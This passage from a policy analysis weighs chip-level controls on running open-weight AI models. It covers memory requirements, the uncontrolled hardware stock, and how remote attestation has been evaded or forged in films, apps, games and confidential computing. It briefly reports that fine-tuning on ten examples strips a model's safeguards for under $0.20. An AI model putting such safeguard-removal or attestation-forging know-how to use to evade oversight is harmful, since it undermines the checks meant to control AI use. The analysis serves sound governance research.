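A pharmacist and a poisoner might ask the same question about a lethal dose, and the chip would do the same calculations for both. The same is true of searching for security flaws. In both cases, the danger depends on what the person does next, away from the computer. A hosted model's provider has the same problem, but it can at least look for a worrying pattern in the customer's requests, which a chip that measures power use can't do.

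Ma and Forzani suggest that a classifier on the chip might one day judge a model's behaviour, which would keep the whole process inside the hardware. They say this depends on progress in interpretability, the study of what a model's internal calculations mean. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* also lists as an open question whether a cloud company could use the data it already collects to recognise inference that involves malicious hacking.

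A classifier of this kind would need access to what people write to their own models and what the models reply. Many users run a model at home mainly to keep that private. The classifier would also have to infer the user's purpose from the text. It might catch blatant requests, as the filters on hosted models do, but it would be a content filter built into a chip. Every machine with that chip would be subject to somebody's judgement about text and to all the errors such filters already make.

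An allowlist moves the judgement from the chip to the authority, which has the advantage of being able to take its time examining a model before signing it. But the authority still has to decide without knowing how people will use the model. If it refuses to sign versions without safeguards, it will stop some harmful uses but also some useful ones, such as the Hugging Face investigation that needed a model willing to analyse malicious code.

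### Checking only the most capable models

The best reply to these objections is that the check could cover only the most capable models running on large systems. Games and hobbyists' small models would then load without a certificate. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* suggests a version of this, and Heim and colleagues propose something similar for cloud companies, which could apply safety rules only to customers who use large amounts of computing.

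This would solve much of the false-alarm problem. Few customers rent enough hardware to train a frontier model, so a cloud company can investigate them individually. Heim and colleagues describe a process in which the company verifies the customer's identity, asks what the hardware is for, compares the answer with how the hardware behaves, and follows up if the two don't seem to match. If 1,000 large jobs produced 30 false alarms, an employee could phone the customer about each one. The authority's backlog would shrink as well. If 500 organisations each wanted approval for ten altered versions of a very large model every year, the authority would have 5,000 reviews to do annually, which a well-funded agency could manage.

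The cloud company would still have to find out which model a customer was running. Heim and colleagues say the company can't currently do this without looking at the customer's code or data, although trusted execution environments might eventually let customers prove which model they are running while keeping the rest private. An exact hash would then be useful, because a customer who wanted the model to be recognised would have no reason to change its weights. The chip would not have to recognise a model whose owner wanted to hide it.

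The harder problem is deciding what counts as a large system. Heim and colleagues have in mind training runs on tens of thousands of connected accelerators, which are easy to notice, but a public model with a trillion weights can run on one server with eight accelerators. A rule that started at thousands of accelerators would affect hardly anyone running public weights, while one that started at eight would cover universities, hospitals and many ordinary businesses, including those that own their servers and have no cloud company to contact them. Even the stricter rule would affect far fewer people than a rule for every gaming card, so the reply is partly right. But the smaller the systems a rule covers, the less it can depend on someone investigating each alarm.

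A chip would also need to recognise the most capable models, and it may have only the number of weights to go by. That number is a rough guide to ability among models released at the same time, but it becomes less reliable as developers learn to get more out of smaller models. A limit that covered only the most dangerous models this year would miss smaller ones that could do the same things later. Regulators could lower the limit in response, but each reduction would cover more of the small research models and harmless fine-tunes that the exemption was meant to protect.

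## How much of the hardware that can run public models could be controlled?

A rule for new AI chips would not affect machines people already own, or new machines from manufacturers it doesn't bind. The size of this gap depends on what a public model needs to run, which is mainly memory.

### How much memory a model needs

For a model to run at a useful speed, the machine has to hold all its weights in fast memory. The amount is roughly

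memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

At 4 bits per weight, a model with 30 billion weights needs 15 GB of memory, which fits on many gaming cards. A model with a trillion weights needs 500 GB, which takes seven accelerators with 80 GB each.

Real requirements are somewhat higher because the machine also needs memory for the text it is processing, which grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users. The formula gives 15.5 GB for Google's Gemma 4 31B at 4 bits, but according to the blog Intelligibberish (2026), the model takes about 20 GB in practice, on a card with 24 GB. The smallest model in the same family runs in about 1.5 GB, which is little enough for a phone.

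The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 are far larger. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3, and that Alibaba planned to publish the 2.4 trillion weights of Qwen3.8.

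| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | 80 GB accelerators, for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | 1 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 408 GB | 6 |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 1,200 GB | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

The computing company Yotta Labs (2026) puts the file that Moonshot published at 1,560 GB, slightly more than the formula suggests. A server with eight 192 GB accelerators has 1,536 GB of memory, which is slightly too little. But AMD's MI355X has 288 GB, and AMD calculates that eight of them can hold Kimi K3 with memory left over. If regulators exempted single servers, as the flexHEG report's view of small clusters might suggest, the exemption would now cover servers that can run even the largest of these models.

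Muse Spark Open doesn't need a server. Meta optimised it for two Mac Studios, which are small desktop computers. Each can have 512 GB of memory, so together they can hold the model at 8 bits per weight. *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (Miller, 2026) lists each at $22,299, including $15,500 for the extra memory, so two cost about $45,000. By the formula, a 4-bit version would fit on one, with some loss of quality.

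Desktop machines can run such a large model at a reasonable speed because it uses only about 42 billion of its 816 billion weights to produce each token. At 8 bits per weight, that is 42 GB. A Mac Studio can read 1,200 GB from memory per second, so the two machines can produce at most 29 tokens a second if they take turns. If the model used all its weights for every token, the limit would be about 1.5 tokens a second.

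Electricity isn't much of an obstacle either. Apple says a single standard wall outlet can power a cluster of four of these machines, according to the journalist Jason Snell (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Mac Studio 2026*).

### How far behind is a gaming card?

In August 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models as capable as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The RTX 5090 cost under $2,500 at the time.

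The estimate draws on scores from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1, a leading closed model from December 2024, scored 75%. LG's EXAONE 4.0, released in July 2025, has 32 billion weights, fits on one card, and scored 74%. Google's Gemma 2, a slightly smaller model released thirteen months before EXAONE 4.0, scored 36%. People who owned a suitable card throughout those thirteen months got most of this improvement for free.

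Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. The estimate is also more than a year old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag for the best open-weight models of any size at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. On hacking tasks, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026. These figures are a minimum for gaming cards, which can't run anything better than the best open-weight model.

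In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecasts that one RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to a model OpenAI released in December 2025, so the forecast implies a lag of about two years between that release and similar performance on one card. Osman's talk is about the growing power of AI on hardware people own, so the forecast is unlikely to reflect scepticism about such hardware. A lag of six months to two years seems reasonable.

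### The cost of removing safeguards

Anyone with a suitable machine can run a public model as its developer released it, and removing the safeguards costs very little more. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten examples compromised a model's safeguards for less than $0.20. This fine-tuning is cheap because the model already has the underlying ability, and only its readiness to respond has to change. Teaching a model something that its developer left out of the training data takes more work.

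Qi and colleagues paid that price to fine-tune a long-outdated OpenAI model, and a model with trillions of weights would cost more. But even if it took 64 accelerators for an hour, renting them at $4 each would cost $256. The experiment also showed that closed models are vulnerable if the company lets customers fine-tune them, though the company can inspect the training examples and close the customer's account.

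An altered model has to be made only once because it is so easy to share, and this matters more for hardware controls than the price of making it. A rule that covered 99% of the world's suitable servers would still leave 1% uncontrolled, and a single server is enough to alter a model. Hardware controls are therefore more likely to limit where people run an altered model than to prevent anyone from making one.

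### Machines outside the rule

The uncontrolled stock includes the data-centre accelerators that companies have already bought, and it is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Most proposals deliberately leave out gaming cards and ordinary computers. A rule that covered Mac Studios would have to cover other desktop computers too, and one that covered every device able to run the smallest version of Gemma would have to cover phones. Apple has shown with the iPhone that it can lock its hardware, but it advertises the Mac Studio partly on its ability to run very large language models.

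Nvidia has a similar incentive. In *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access*, Delgado (2026) says that eight of the company's small DGX Spark desktops can run Muse Spark Open together, and praises open-source technology for letting users "control what models they run". A lock would take away some of that control, which is part of what these customers are paying for.

Gomes notes that chip production at the frontier is highly concentrated, with Nvidia designing most of the chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC making them. Production of hardware that can only run models is much less concentrated. Meta released Muse Spark Open with optimisations for chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. Google also designs its own accelerators, called TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that about 800,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million Nvidia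 H100s. All five chip designers are American, so a US law could in principle bind them all, but it would have to reach well beyond Nvidia.

US law couldn't make Huawei add a lock to its Ascend accelerators, which are still a small part of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's Ascend data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. This is a severe handicap for a company trying to train the world's best model, but it matters much less for running a published model, because one copy needs only a tiny fraction of that capacity.

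China's government could require such a lock itself. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that it could also stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, but evidently does not yet consider the risk unacceptable. Webster thinks cyber threats to China's own interests might change this. As long as the government allows companies to publish a model, it has little apparent reason to block Huawei's chips from running it.

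### A shrinking share of a fixed amount

Gomes proposes covering only new chips and letting the uncontrolled share shrink, and compares this plan to the phase-outs of leaded petrol and of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damaged the ozone layer. Both phase-outs allowed a transition of several years while new products met a stricter standard.

These comparisons are imperfect because governments also cut off the supply of the harmful substance, so an old car couldn't burn leaded petrol for long after filling stations stopped selling it. Model weights don't run out as fuel does, so an old accelerator can keep running the same model until the chip fails, and its owner can copy the model to another machine.

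The arithmetic does support Gomes on the share. Suppose all chips are uncontrolled on the day a rule takes effect, and every chip sold afterwards is controlled. If total capacity then grows by a factor *g* each year and no old chips wear out, the uncontrolled share after *t* years is

1 ÷ *g*^*t*.

If capacity doubles every year, the share falls to 12.5% in three years. It would fall faster at the recent growth rate of chip sales, and faster still at the 4.6 times a year that Epoch AI calculates for "agentic inference capacity", a measure of how much work chips can do when they run AI agents.

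| Yearly growth in capacity | Uncontrolled share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Uncontrolled amount after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | Unchanged |
| 2.5 times | 40% | 16% | 6.4% | Unchanged |
| 4.6 times | 22% | 4.7% | 1.0% | Unchanged |

Gomes's reply is a good one for training, because the uncontrolled share of the world's computing capacity matters most in a race to build the most capable model. Suppose the world has 100 units of capacity when the rule takes effect, and the largest training run uses 10 of them. If both double every year, the largest run will use 80 units after three years and 160 after four, which is more than all the uncontrolled chips in the world could provide. Long before that, the owners of a few thousand old chips would be too far behind to compete.

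The capacity to run a model that is already public depends on the amount of uncontrolled hardware rather than its share of the world total, because the model's requirements don't grow. Suppose the uncontrolled stock includes a million accelerators with 80 GB of memory each. In servers of eight, they could run 125,000 copies of a trillion-weight model at once. Three years later they could still run as many, even though their share of world capacity had fallen to 12.5%.

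Old chips wear out slowly. If one in ten failed or was scrapped each year, 73% would remain after three years and 35% after ten, enough to run about 44,000 copies of a model. Data centres may replace their accelerators sooner, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. But the replaced chips may be sold second-hand at prices more people can afford.

The stock of uncontrolled hardware would also be much larger by the time controls were ready. On the CNAS timetable, the most important controls would take 18 months to four years to develop. If capacity keeps growing 2.5 times a year, the uncontrolled stock will be about 4 times its present size after 18 months and 39 times after four years. Growth may well slow before then, but delaying the rule by a year or two could still easily add more uncontrolled hardware than would wear out in a decade.

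Old hardware will also become more useful as developers publish better small models, as it did between Gemma 2 and EXAONE 4.0. A government might be able to prevent some of that by restricting future releases, but the models that are already public are useful enough to matter. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that produced Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

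The share does matter somewhat for misuse where attackers and defenders compete. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turn them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders with newer hardware and better models might find such flaws earlier and deliver fixes faster, which would gradually make the old model less dangerous. This wouldn't help with fraud that relies on fooling people, or with knowledge that stays dangerous however good the newest models are.

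### What the price of hardware still prevents

For the largest models and the heaviest users, cost is already a substantial barrier. Webster writes that the most capable open models can need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. Yotta Labs reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for offering Kimi K3 as a service. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $1.9 million.

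Even Moonshot didn't have enough hardware to meet demand. It stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled the model (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

These figures are for serving many people at once, and one patient user needs much less hardware. Eight accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $240,000, and the two Mac Studios for Muse Spark Open cost less than a fifth of that. A casual user won't spend $45,000 to avoid a chatbot's refusals, but a criminal group that expected to make $100,000 might, and a company could afford to.

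The two Macs would be too slow for large-scale work, however. At 29 tokens a second, they produce about 2.5 million tokens a day. Someone who wanted a billion a day, perhaps to run thousands of automated scams, would need 400 pairs, costing about $18 million. Handling many requests at once would make the hardware more productive, but even with a tenfold improvement it would cost about $1.8 million. At that scale, data-centre accelerators make more sense, and those are the chips most proposals would control.

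New controls would therefore most affect people who need a lot of computing power and can't get enough of it from old chips, smugglers or uncontrolled manufacturers. They would have far less effect on someone who needs to run only one copy of a model. The hardware that person needs for a given level of capability is also getting cheaper. If Osman is right, a gaming card already on sale in 2025 will be able to run a model that matches GLM-5.2 by around the end of 2027. On the CNAS timetable, even if the leading chip companies started work at the beginning of 2027, the most important controls wouldn't be ready until mid-2028 at the earliest.

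## Does remote attestation work where it is deployed?

Most of the controls proposed for AI chips don't exist yet, but remote attestation is already in daily use. Film players, phone apps, online games and cloud services use it to check what a device is running, and a device that fails the check is denied content, data or access. How well this works depends on how hard the proof is to fake and how much the device's owner wants what is being withheld.

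### How a device proves what it is running

Intel's trusted execution environment, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), runs programs in protected areas called enclaves. *SGX.Fail*, by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, describes how an enclave proves to a remote party that it is genuine.

SGX attestation starts with secrets that Intel places in the chip at manufacture. When SGX is first set up, the processor obtains a private attestation key from Intel's server and seals it so that only one of Intel's enclaves can use it.

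Suppose a film player needs the keys to a disc. The processor first measures the player by computing a cryptographic hash of its initial code and data. The processor adds a second hash that identifies the developer, and Intel's enclave signs the report with the attestation key.

The player sends the signed report to the verifier, which here is the player company's server. The server passes it to Intel, which can confirm that a genuine chip signed it. Intel also returns a status, where "trusted" means the machine has the fixes for all known faults and "out of date" means it still has a known fault. The server checks that the measurement is the one it expects, then decides whether to send the keys.

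The report must also be fresh, or a device could pass once and keep reusing the result. One version of Android's system addresses this by requiring each report to include a new random number supplied by the app's developer, according to *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026).

PCs can do something similar with a trusted platform module (TPM), which is either a small security chip or a protected part of the processor. The TPM records measurements of the software that starts the machine and can sign them.

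In each case the measurement describes the software at the moment it started. The verifier can't learn from it whether that software has a flaw or what the owner will do with the results. The signature doesn't necessarily identify the machine either. Intel's original scheme protects the owner's privacy by letting a chip sign as a member of a large group, so the verifier learns only that the chip is genuine. An operating licence would need a signature that identifies the specific chip named in it.

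### Withholding a film

Playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs was an early mass-market use of SGX. CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play them on PCs, and it kept the decryption keys in an enclave, so a PC without SGX could not get the keys.

Intel then dropped SGX from its consumer processors, starting with the 11th generation. gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (January 2022) reported that Ultra HD Blu-ray discs won't play on the newer chips, and Intel confirms this. CyberLink's *Why can't I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* says that supporting the discs on those chips is no longer feasible. It advises customers to keep using 7th to 10th generation processors, and to check before they update Windows or Intel's drivers, because an update could end playback on the older processors too.

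People who had bought the discs legally therefore had to choose between watching them and keeping their computers up to date. People with pirated copies were unaffected because a decrypted film needs no key. The studios had relied on a feature that another company controlled and had its own reasons to drop. A government that relied on Nvidia's attestation would be in the same position unless it also required Nvidia to keep supporting that feature.

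### Withholding an app

Android app developers can use a Google service called Play Integrity. The phone sends Google evidence about itself, and Google returns a signed verdict for the developer's server to read. In *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration*, Elliott and Lynch (2025) list what the verdict can cover, including whether the app is unmodified, whether Google has certified the device, and whether the device has recent security updates. They suggest checking when a user signs in, transfers money, joins a multiplayer game or generates AI content.

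Since May 2025, verdicts on Android 13 and later have required evidence from the phone's hardware, which Google (2024) says makes them much harder and more expensive to fake. The developer still chooses how strict a verdict to require. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* says that a phone whose owner has taken full control of its software can still pass the most basic level.

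Elliott and Lynch, who both work for Google, say that apps using these features see 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. But this figure compares apps that chose the service with apps that didn't. MacDonald and Herwig found that popular apps were the most likely to have adopted it, and that most apps using it also had other defences, such as checks for altered phones. Some of the 80% difference is probably due to those defences, and to adopters taking security more seriously in general.

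Most apps don't use attestation. MacDonald and Herwig examined 125,421 apps in April 2025 and found that roughly 90% contained no trace of Play Integrity or its predecessor, SafetyNet. Among 12,847 apps with "bank" in their internal names, about 2.5% referred to Play Integrity. Another 8% referred only to SafetyNet, which Google had shut down that January. MacDonald and Herwig infer that these apps either never relied on the check for anything important or let users in when it failed. The sample includes apps last updated as long ago as 2017, so attestation is probably more common among apps that people actually use. Still, it seems that many developers would rather accept some abuse than risk turning customers away.

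(Google also proposed a similar check for websites, Web Environment Integrity, but dropped it after strong opposition.)

### Withholding a match

Online game companies have published some of the best measurements of what attestation achieves. A company that runs the servers can refuse to match a player with anyone else, and without opponents the player has no reason to cheat.

*Call of Duty* uses remote attestation through Microsoft's servers. Some games let the PC check itself and report the result, but cheating software can fake that report, as Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2025) points out. Since June 2026, players whose PCs fail attestation have been able to play only against each other, on one small map in *Black Ops 7* and in a casual mode in *Warzone*, according to Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2026). The same applies to anyone who joins a group with them.

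Some honest players also fail the check, because certain versions of AMD's TPM firmware return an error even when the owner has set everything up correctly. The owner has to install updated firmware, which some motherboard makers hadn't yet released in 2025.

EA's *Battlefield 6* requires a TPM and Secure Boot. During its test weekends in August 2025, the share of players with Secure Boot on rose from 62.5% to 92.5%, according to Windows Central's *Battlefield 6 says its kernel-level anticheat EA Javelin has been a huge success*. Players change that setting in the PC's start-up menu, which many people have never opened. Ordinary users will evidently accept some trouble if they want what the verifier is offering.

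EA publishes a "match infection rate" for Battlefield 6, the share of matches affected by at least one confirmed or suspected cheater. The rate averaged about 2.3% to 2.5% in the month after launch. It was much higher by May 2026, when EA introduced ranked matches and switched on several new defences. EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026) reports that the rate fell sharply for a week, then climbed back after most cheat makers began faking compliance with the TPM requirement.

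EA had known about these fakes but tolerated them because some honest players had faulty motherboards and couldn't pass a strict check. After warning players for weeks, it began strict enforcement on 28 August. By then 98.76% of players complied fully, and EA says most of the rest were faking compliance or had links to cheating or automated play.

| Date in 2026 | Matches with a suspected cheater | State of the TPM check |
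|---|---|---|
| 11 May | 5.61% | Exceptions allowed; new defences about to start |
| 19 May | 3.14% | Exceptions allowed; new defences running for a week |
| 31 May | 5.52%, after a revision | Exceptions allowed; cheat makers using them |
| 30 June | 6.59% | Exceptions allowed; warnings not yet begun |
| 1 August | 4.64% | Warnings only |
| 25 August | 2.89% | Three days before strict enforcement |
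| 31 August | 3.24% | Three days after |

The June figure comes from EA and the August figures from Kicevski (2026), in *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%*. These figures don't show that strict enforcement worked, because the rate fell before enforcement began and rose slightly afterwards, though three days is too short to judge. EA also changed its formula on 28 August to stop counting very good players whom others had wrongly reported, so the August figures may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

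*Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September* (Kicevski, 2026) covers the first full month of strict enforcement. EA blocked nearly twice as many attempts that month as in June (226,592), but fewer than in December 2025 (580,389), when the infection rate was between 2% and 3.1%. The count rises when the defence improves and also when more people try to cheat, so it is weak evidence of either.

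The clearest result is from May, when a group of new defences cut the infection rate by 44% in eight days. Cheat makers had reversed nearly all of that drop by the end of the month. EA could then tighten the check, because cheaters must reconnect to its servers for each match.

### Withholding data from a cloud company

In films, apps and games, a company checks its customer's machine. In cloud computing, the customer checks the company's machine and withholds its data until it has proof that the company can't read it, which the industry calls confidential computing. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says this is attractive because one company can run the chip while another secures it and a third controls the data.

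Intel's newer system for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both protect a whole virtual machine, a rented share of a server that behaves like a separate computer. Nvidia has added similar protection to its data-centre GPUs and runs a service that checks their reports. A customer who rents both a processor and a GPU needs proof about each. Intel offers a combined check, in which its service verifies the processor's report, forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia and returns the two results together.

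Nobody can easily measure how much snooping remote attestation has prevented, because a cloud company that read its customers' data probably wouldn't disclose it. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who have tried to defeat the protection.

### Trusting machines with known faults

Van Schaik and colleagues studied what happens after someone finds a fault in SGX. Intel writes a fix, but the operating system can't deliver it in a way that restores the machine's "trusted" status, because SGX assumes the operating system may be hostile. For the machines in the study, the fix had to come in a firmware update from the motherboard's manufacturer, which the owner usually had to install by hand.

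The researchers collected firmware updates from six manufacturers and looked for fixes to six serious faults. After a fault became public, the typical manufacturer took 52 days to release fixes for half its affected products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo took 125. By contrast, one study of ordinary software found that 78.8% of security flaws had a fix by the day they became public.

Because of these delays, a verifier must either reject machines that are out of date or accept machines with publicly known faults. The six faults became public on five dates between May 2018 and November 2020. If each disclosure left a typical machine out of date for 52 days, the machine would have failed a strict check on 260 of the 955 days between the first disclosure and the end of 2020, or 27%. This assumes that its owner installed every update immediately, which most people don't do.

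CyberLink chose to let PowerDVD accept machines that Intel had reported as out of date, and the researchers obtained the keys that protect Ultra HD films. EA made much the same choice with its TPM exceptions.

Even a strict verifier can accept a vulnerable machine if the chipmaker wrongly reports it as trusted. Secret Network, a blockchain that promises to keep its users' transactions private, gave its master key to any machine that passed attestation. In August 2022 researchers disclosed a new fault in some Intel processors. Two months later, Intel was still reporting affected machines as trusted, and it planned to continue until as late as March 2023. Van Schaik and colleagues bought one of these servers, joined the network, whose tokens were then worth about $150 million, and obtained the master key. The key could decrypt every private transaction since the feature began in 2020, although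 they decrypted only their own. After they reported the problem, Intel moved the status change up to November for some machines, but didn't update popular servers and desktops until January 2023.

### Forged reports

In autumn 2025, academics showed that an attacker could forge attestation reports. WireTap, disclosed in September, worked on older Intel servers. In October, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, which works on current systems from Intel and AMD. Both attacks require physical access to the machine, and the equipment for each costs less than $1,000.

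The TEE.fail team obtained the private keys that sign attestation reports. They then produced a report with nonsense software measurements for a protected machine, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.

Nvidia's GPU attestation also failed, without any attack on the GPU itself. It relies on a protected virtual machine on the CPU, so anyone who can forge the CPU's report can also mislead the customer about the GPU. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that an attacker could run AI workloads without protection while the customer saw a valid certificate.

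Intel and AMD both replied that they had never promised to prevent this kind of physical attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's view that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix because it also considers them out of scope. AMD had given the same answer to an earlier physical attack.

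Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against", which fits how companies sell the technology. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), an Ars Technica article, quotes Nvidia as promising protection from cloud providers "or anyone with physical access to the servers". The article counts more than a dozen other organisations whose assurances were confusing, misleading or false. But AMD had at least published the limits of its system in advance, so customers could have known them.

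The practical damage so far seems small. When the team disclosed TEE.fail, there was no evidence that anyone had used it outside a laboratory, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail side-channel attack* (2025). Meta also told Ars Technica that WhatsApp's servers have safeguards that would stop an attacker from impersonating them.

In December 2025 AMD released fixes for another flaw that requires physical access, even though its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also places that flaw outside the threat model. In February 2026 it issued firmware updates for several more weaknesses in its server chips. TEE.fail is harder to fix because the weakness is in how the chips encrypt memory. The Ritual engineer writes that no update can change this and that the weakness will last as long as the hardware.

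Attacks on attestation don't always require physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes a flaw, presented in 2026, that let a malicious cloud company forge AMD's attestation reports every time, using only software. AMD can't call this attack out of scope, because the main purpose of SEV-SNP is to protect customers from the cloud company's software.

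### Who has the machine?

The Ritual engineer argues that people had been treating three guarantees as one: that data in a protected environment stays private, that particular software is running on a genuine chip, and that a known party has physical custody of the chip. Protected environments are meant to provide the first and attestation reports the second, but neither establishes who has custody. After TEE.fail, a verifier who doesn't know that can't rely on the first two.

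Large cloud companies can supply the missing promise. Their data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, so someone with $1,000 of equipment would still have to get in and avoid leaving witnesses. According to the same post, Microsoft and Amazon sign a statement that the machine is in their cloud. Google's standard service proves that the chip is genuine and runs firmware that Google published, but someone could run the same firmware in a basement and get a report that looks identical. Google was reportedly working on this in 2026. Intel has published a standard way for any data-centre operator to vouch for its own processors, but hadn't yet released the tools. (Vouching for who controls a chip is different from checking its location, which some proposals for exported chips would do.)

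The blockchain networks that relied on attestation originally planned to let anyone join with a home machine that could pass it. According to the post, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had other controls on who could join or added them. Secret Network now admits machines in Microsoft's cloud automatically, while most other machines need approval.

| Deployment | What the verifier can withhold | Who has the machine | Main weakness so far |
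|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra HD Blu-ray on PCs | Keys to the film | The customer under suspicion | Accepted machines with known faults; Intel dropped the feature |
| Android apps | Sign-in, payments and online features | The user under suspicion | Most apps don't check |
| Online games | Matches against other players | The player under suspicion | Cheat makers faked compliance |
| Confidential computing | The customer's data | The cloud company | Forged reports, mostly by someone with physical access |

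A home user who wanted to forge an attestation report would already have physical access to the hardware, which guards are meant to prevent in a data centre. The equipment for the TEE.fail attack would add about 0.4% to the cost of a server with eight $30,000 accelerators. The attack may well fail on a future chip designed to resist physical tampering by its owner, but the makers of today's chips have said they aren't trying to stop it.

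This matters for any scheme that uses attestation to decide whether a chip at home gets its next operating licence. Attestation could be good enough in a guarded data centre, where regulators would be trusting the cloud company as well as the chip but could inspect the company's premises.

### Who needs the verifier?

Even an unforgeable report would not by itself constrain someone who runs a public model at home. Their computer could produce an accurate report that it was running an altered model, but they have no reason to send the report to anyone.

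EA could change the settings on nearly a third of *Battlefield* players' PCs because the players needed its servers to play. Elliott and Lynch's suggestion that apps check a phone before generating AI content would work the same way, since the model runs on the developer's server and the developer can refuse the request.

A government could try to deter home users by having unrelated services, such as banks or games companies, turn away any computer running an unapproved model. But an attestation report describes one machine at one moment, so the owner could close the model before logging in to the bank, or keep an older computer for either banking or running the model. Banks would also have to be willing to do this, and the Android figures suggest that many are reluctant to turn customers away even to protect their own accounts.

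Someone who rents eight accelerators for a trillion-weight model depends on the cloud company every time they run the model. The company can therefore make a check a condition of the rental and, as EA did, tighten the check if customers find a way around it. The company loses that power as soon as the customer buys a server and moves the weights to it.

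## Why was trusted computing resisted, and what became of it?

Hardware that gives an outsider some power over its owner needs willing buyers, unless a law leaves them no choice. Between 1993 and 2023, the US government, Intel, Microsoft and Google each proposed such controls for phones, computers or browsers. Each met strong opposition and largely gave up, though not always mainly because of the opposition. Parts of the technology later became standard.

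### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Police with a court order could combine the halves and listen to the calls.

Civil liberties groups objected to the surveillance that the Clipper chip would allow. Cryptographers complained that the NSA was keeping the algorithm secret, so nobody else could check it. Manufacturers doubted that foreigners would buy a phone whose key was held by the US government. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80% of Americans opposed the chip after hearing what it did.

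That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Labs, found a weakness in the part of the Clipper system that gave the police access. A user could keep the encryption while denying the police usable access. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a 2025 post against controls on AI chips, cites Clipper as a warning that backdoors help "malicious parties". But the weakness Blaze found let the chip's own user escape the control and didn't expose anyone's calls, which makes it a more awkward precedent for people who want to restrain the owners of AI chips.

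The government never made Clipper compulsory. AT&T sold very few of the phones, and the project had effectively ended by 1996. Clipper had to compete with PGP, a free program released in 1991 that offered strong encryption without giving the police a way to decrypt messages. A locked AI chip would face the same problem as long as people could buy unlocked ones.

### The Pentium III serial number

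In January 1999 Intel announced that each Pentium III, its next processor, would have a unique serial number that software could read. Intel expected online shops to use the number to recognise customers, and companies to use it to track their computers. Within days, the privacy groups Junkbusters and EPIC called for a boycott under the slogan "Big Brother Inside". They feared that websites would use the number to link everything a person did online, and users couldn't delete it as they could a cookie.

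Intel quickly promised software that would switch the number off by default. The German magazine *c't* then reported that other software could switch it back on without the owner noticing. Schneier pointed out that the number was poor proof of identity, because a program on the owner's computer had to report it and could report a false one.

In 2000 Intel decided to leave the serial number out of its next generation of processors. The protest was probably the main reason, but Intel also had little to lose, since hardly anyone had built a service that needed the number. Designers of operating licences for AI chips couldn't drop such identifiers so easily, because each licence has to specify one chip.

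### Palladium

Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance in 1999. It wrote the standard for the TPM, the component that records which software a PC loads as it starts. In June 2002 Microsoft revealed a more ambitious project, Palladium. It would run sensitive programs in a compartment that the rest of Windows couldn't read, let a program lock its data so that only an unaltered copy of the same program could open it, and prove to outsiders which program was running.

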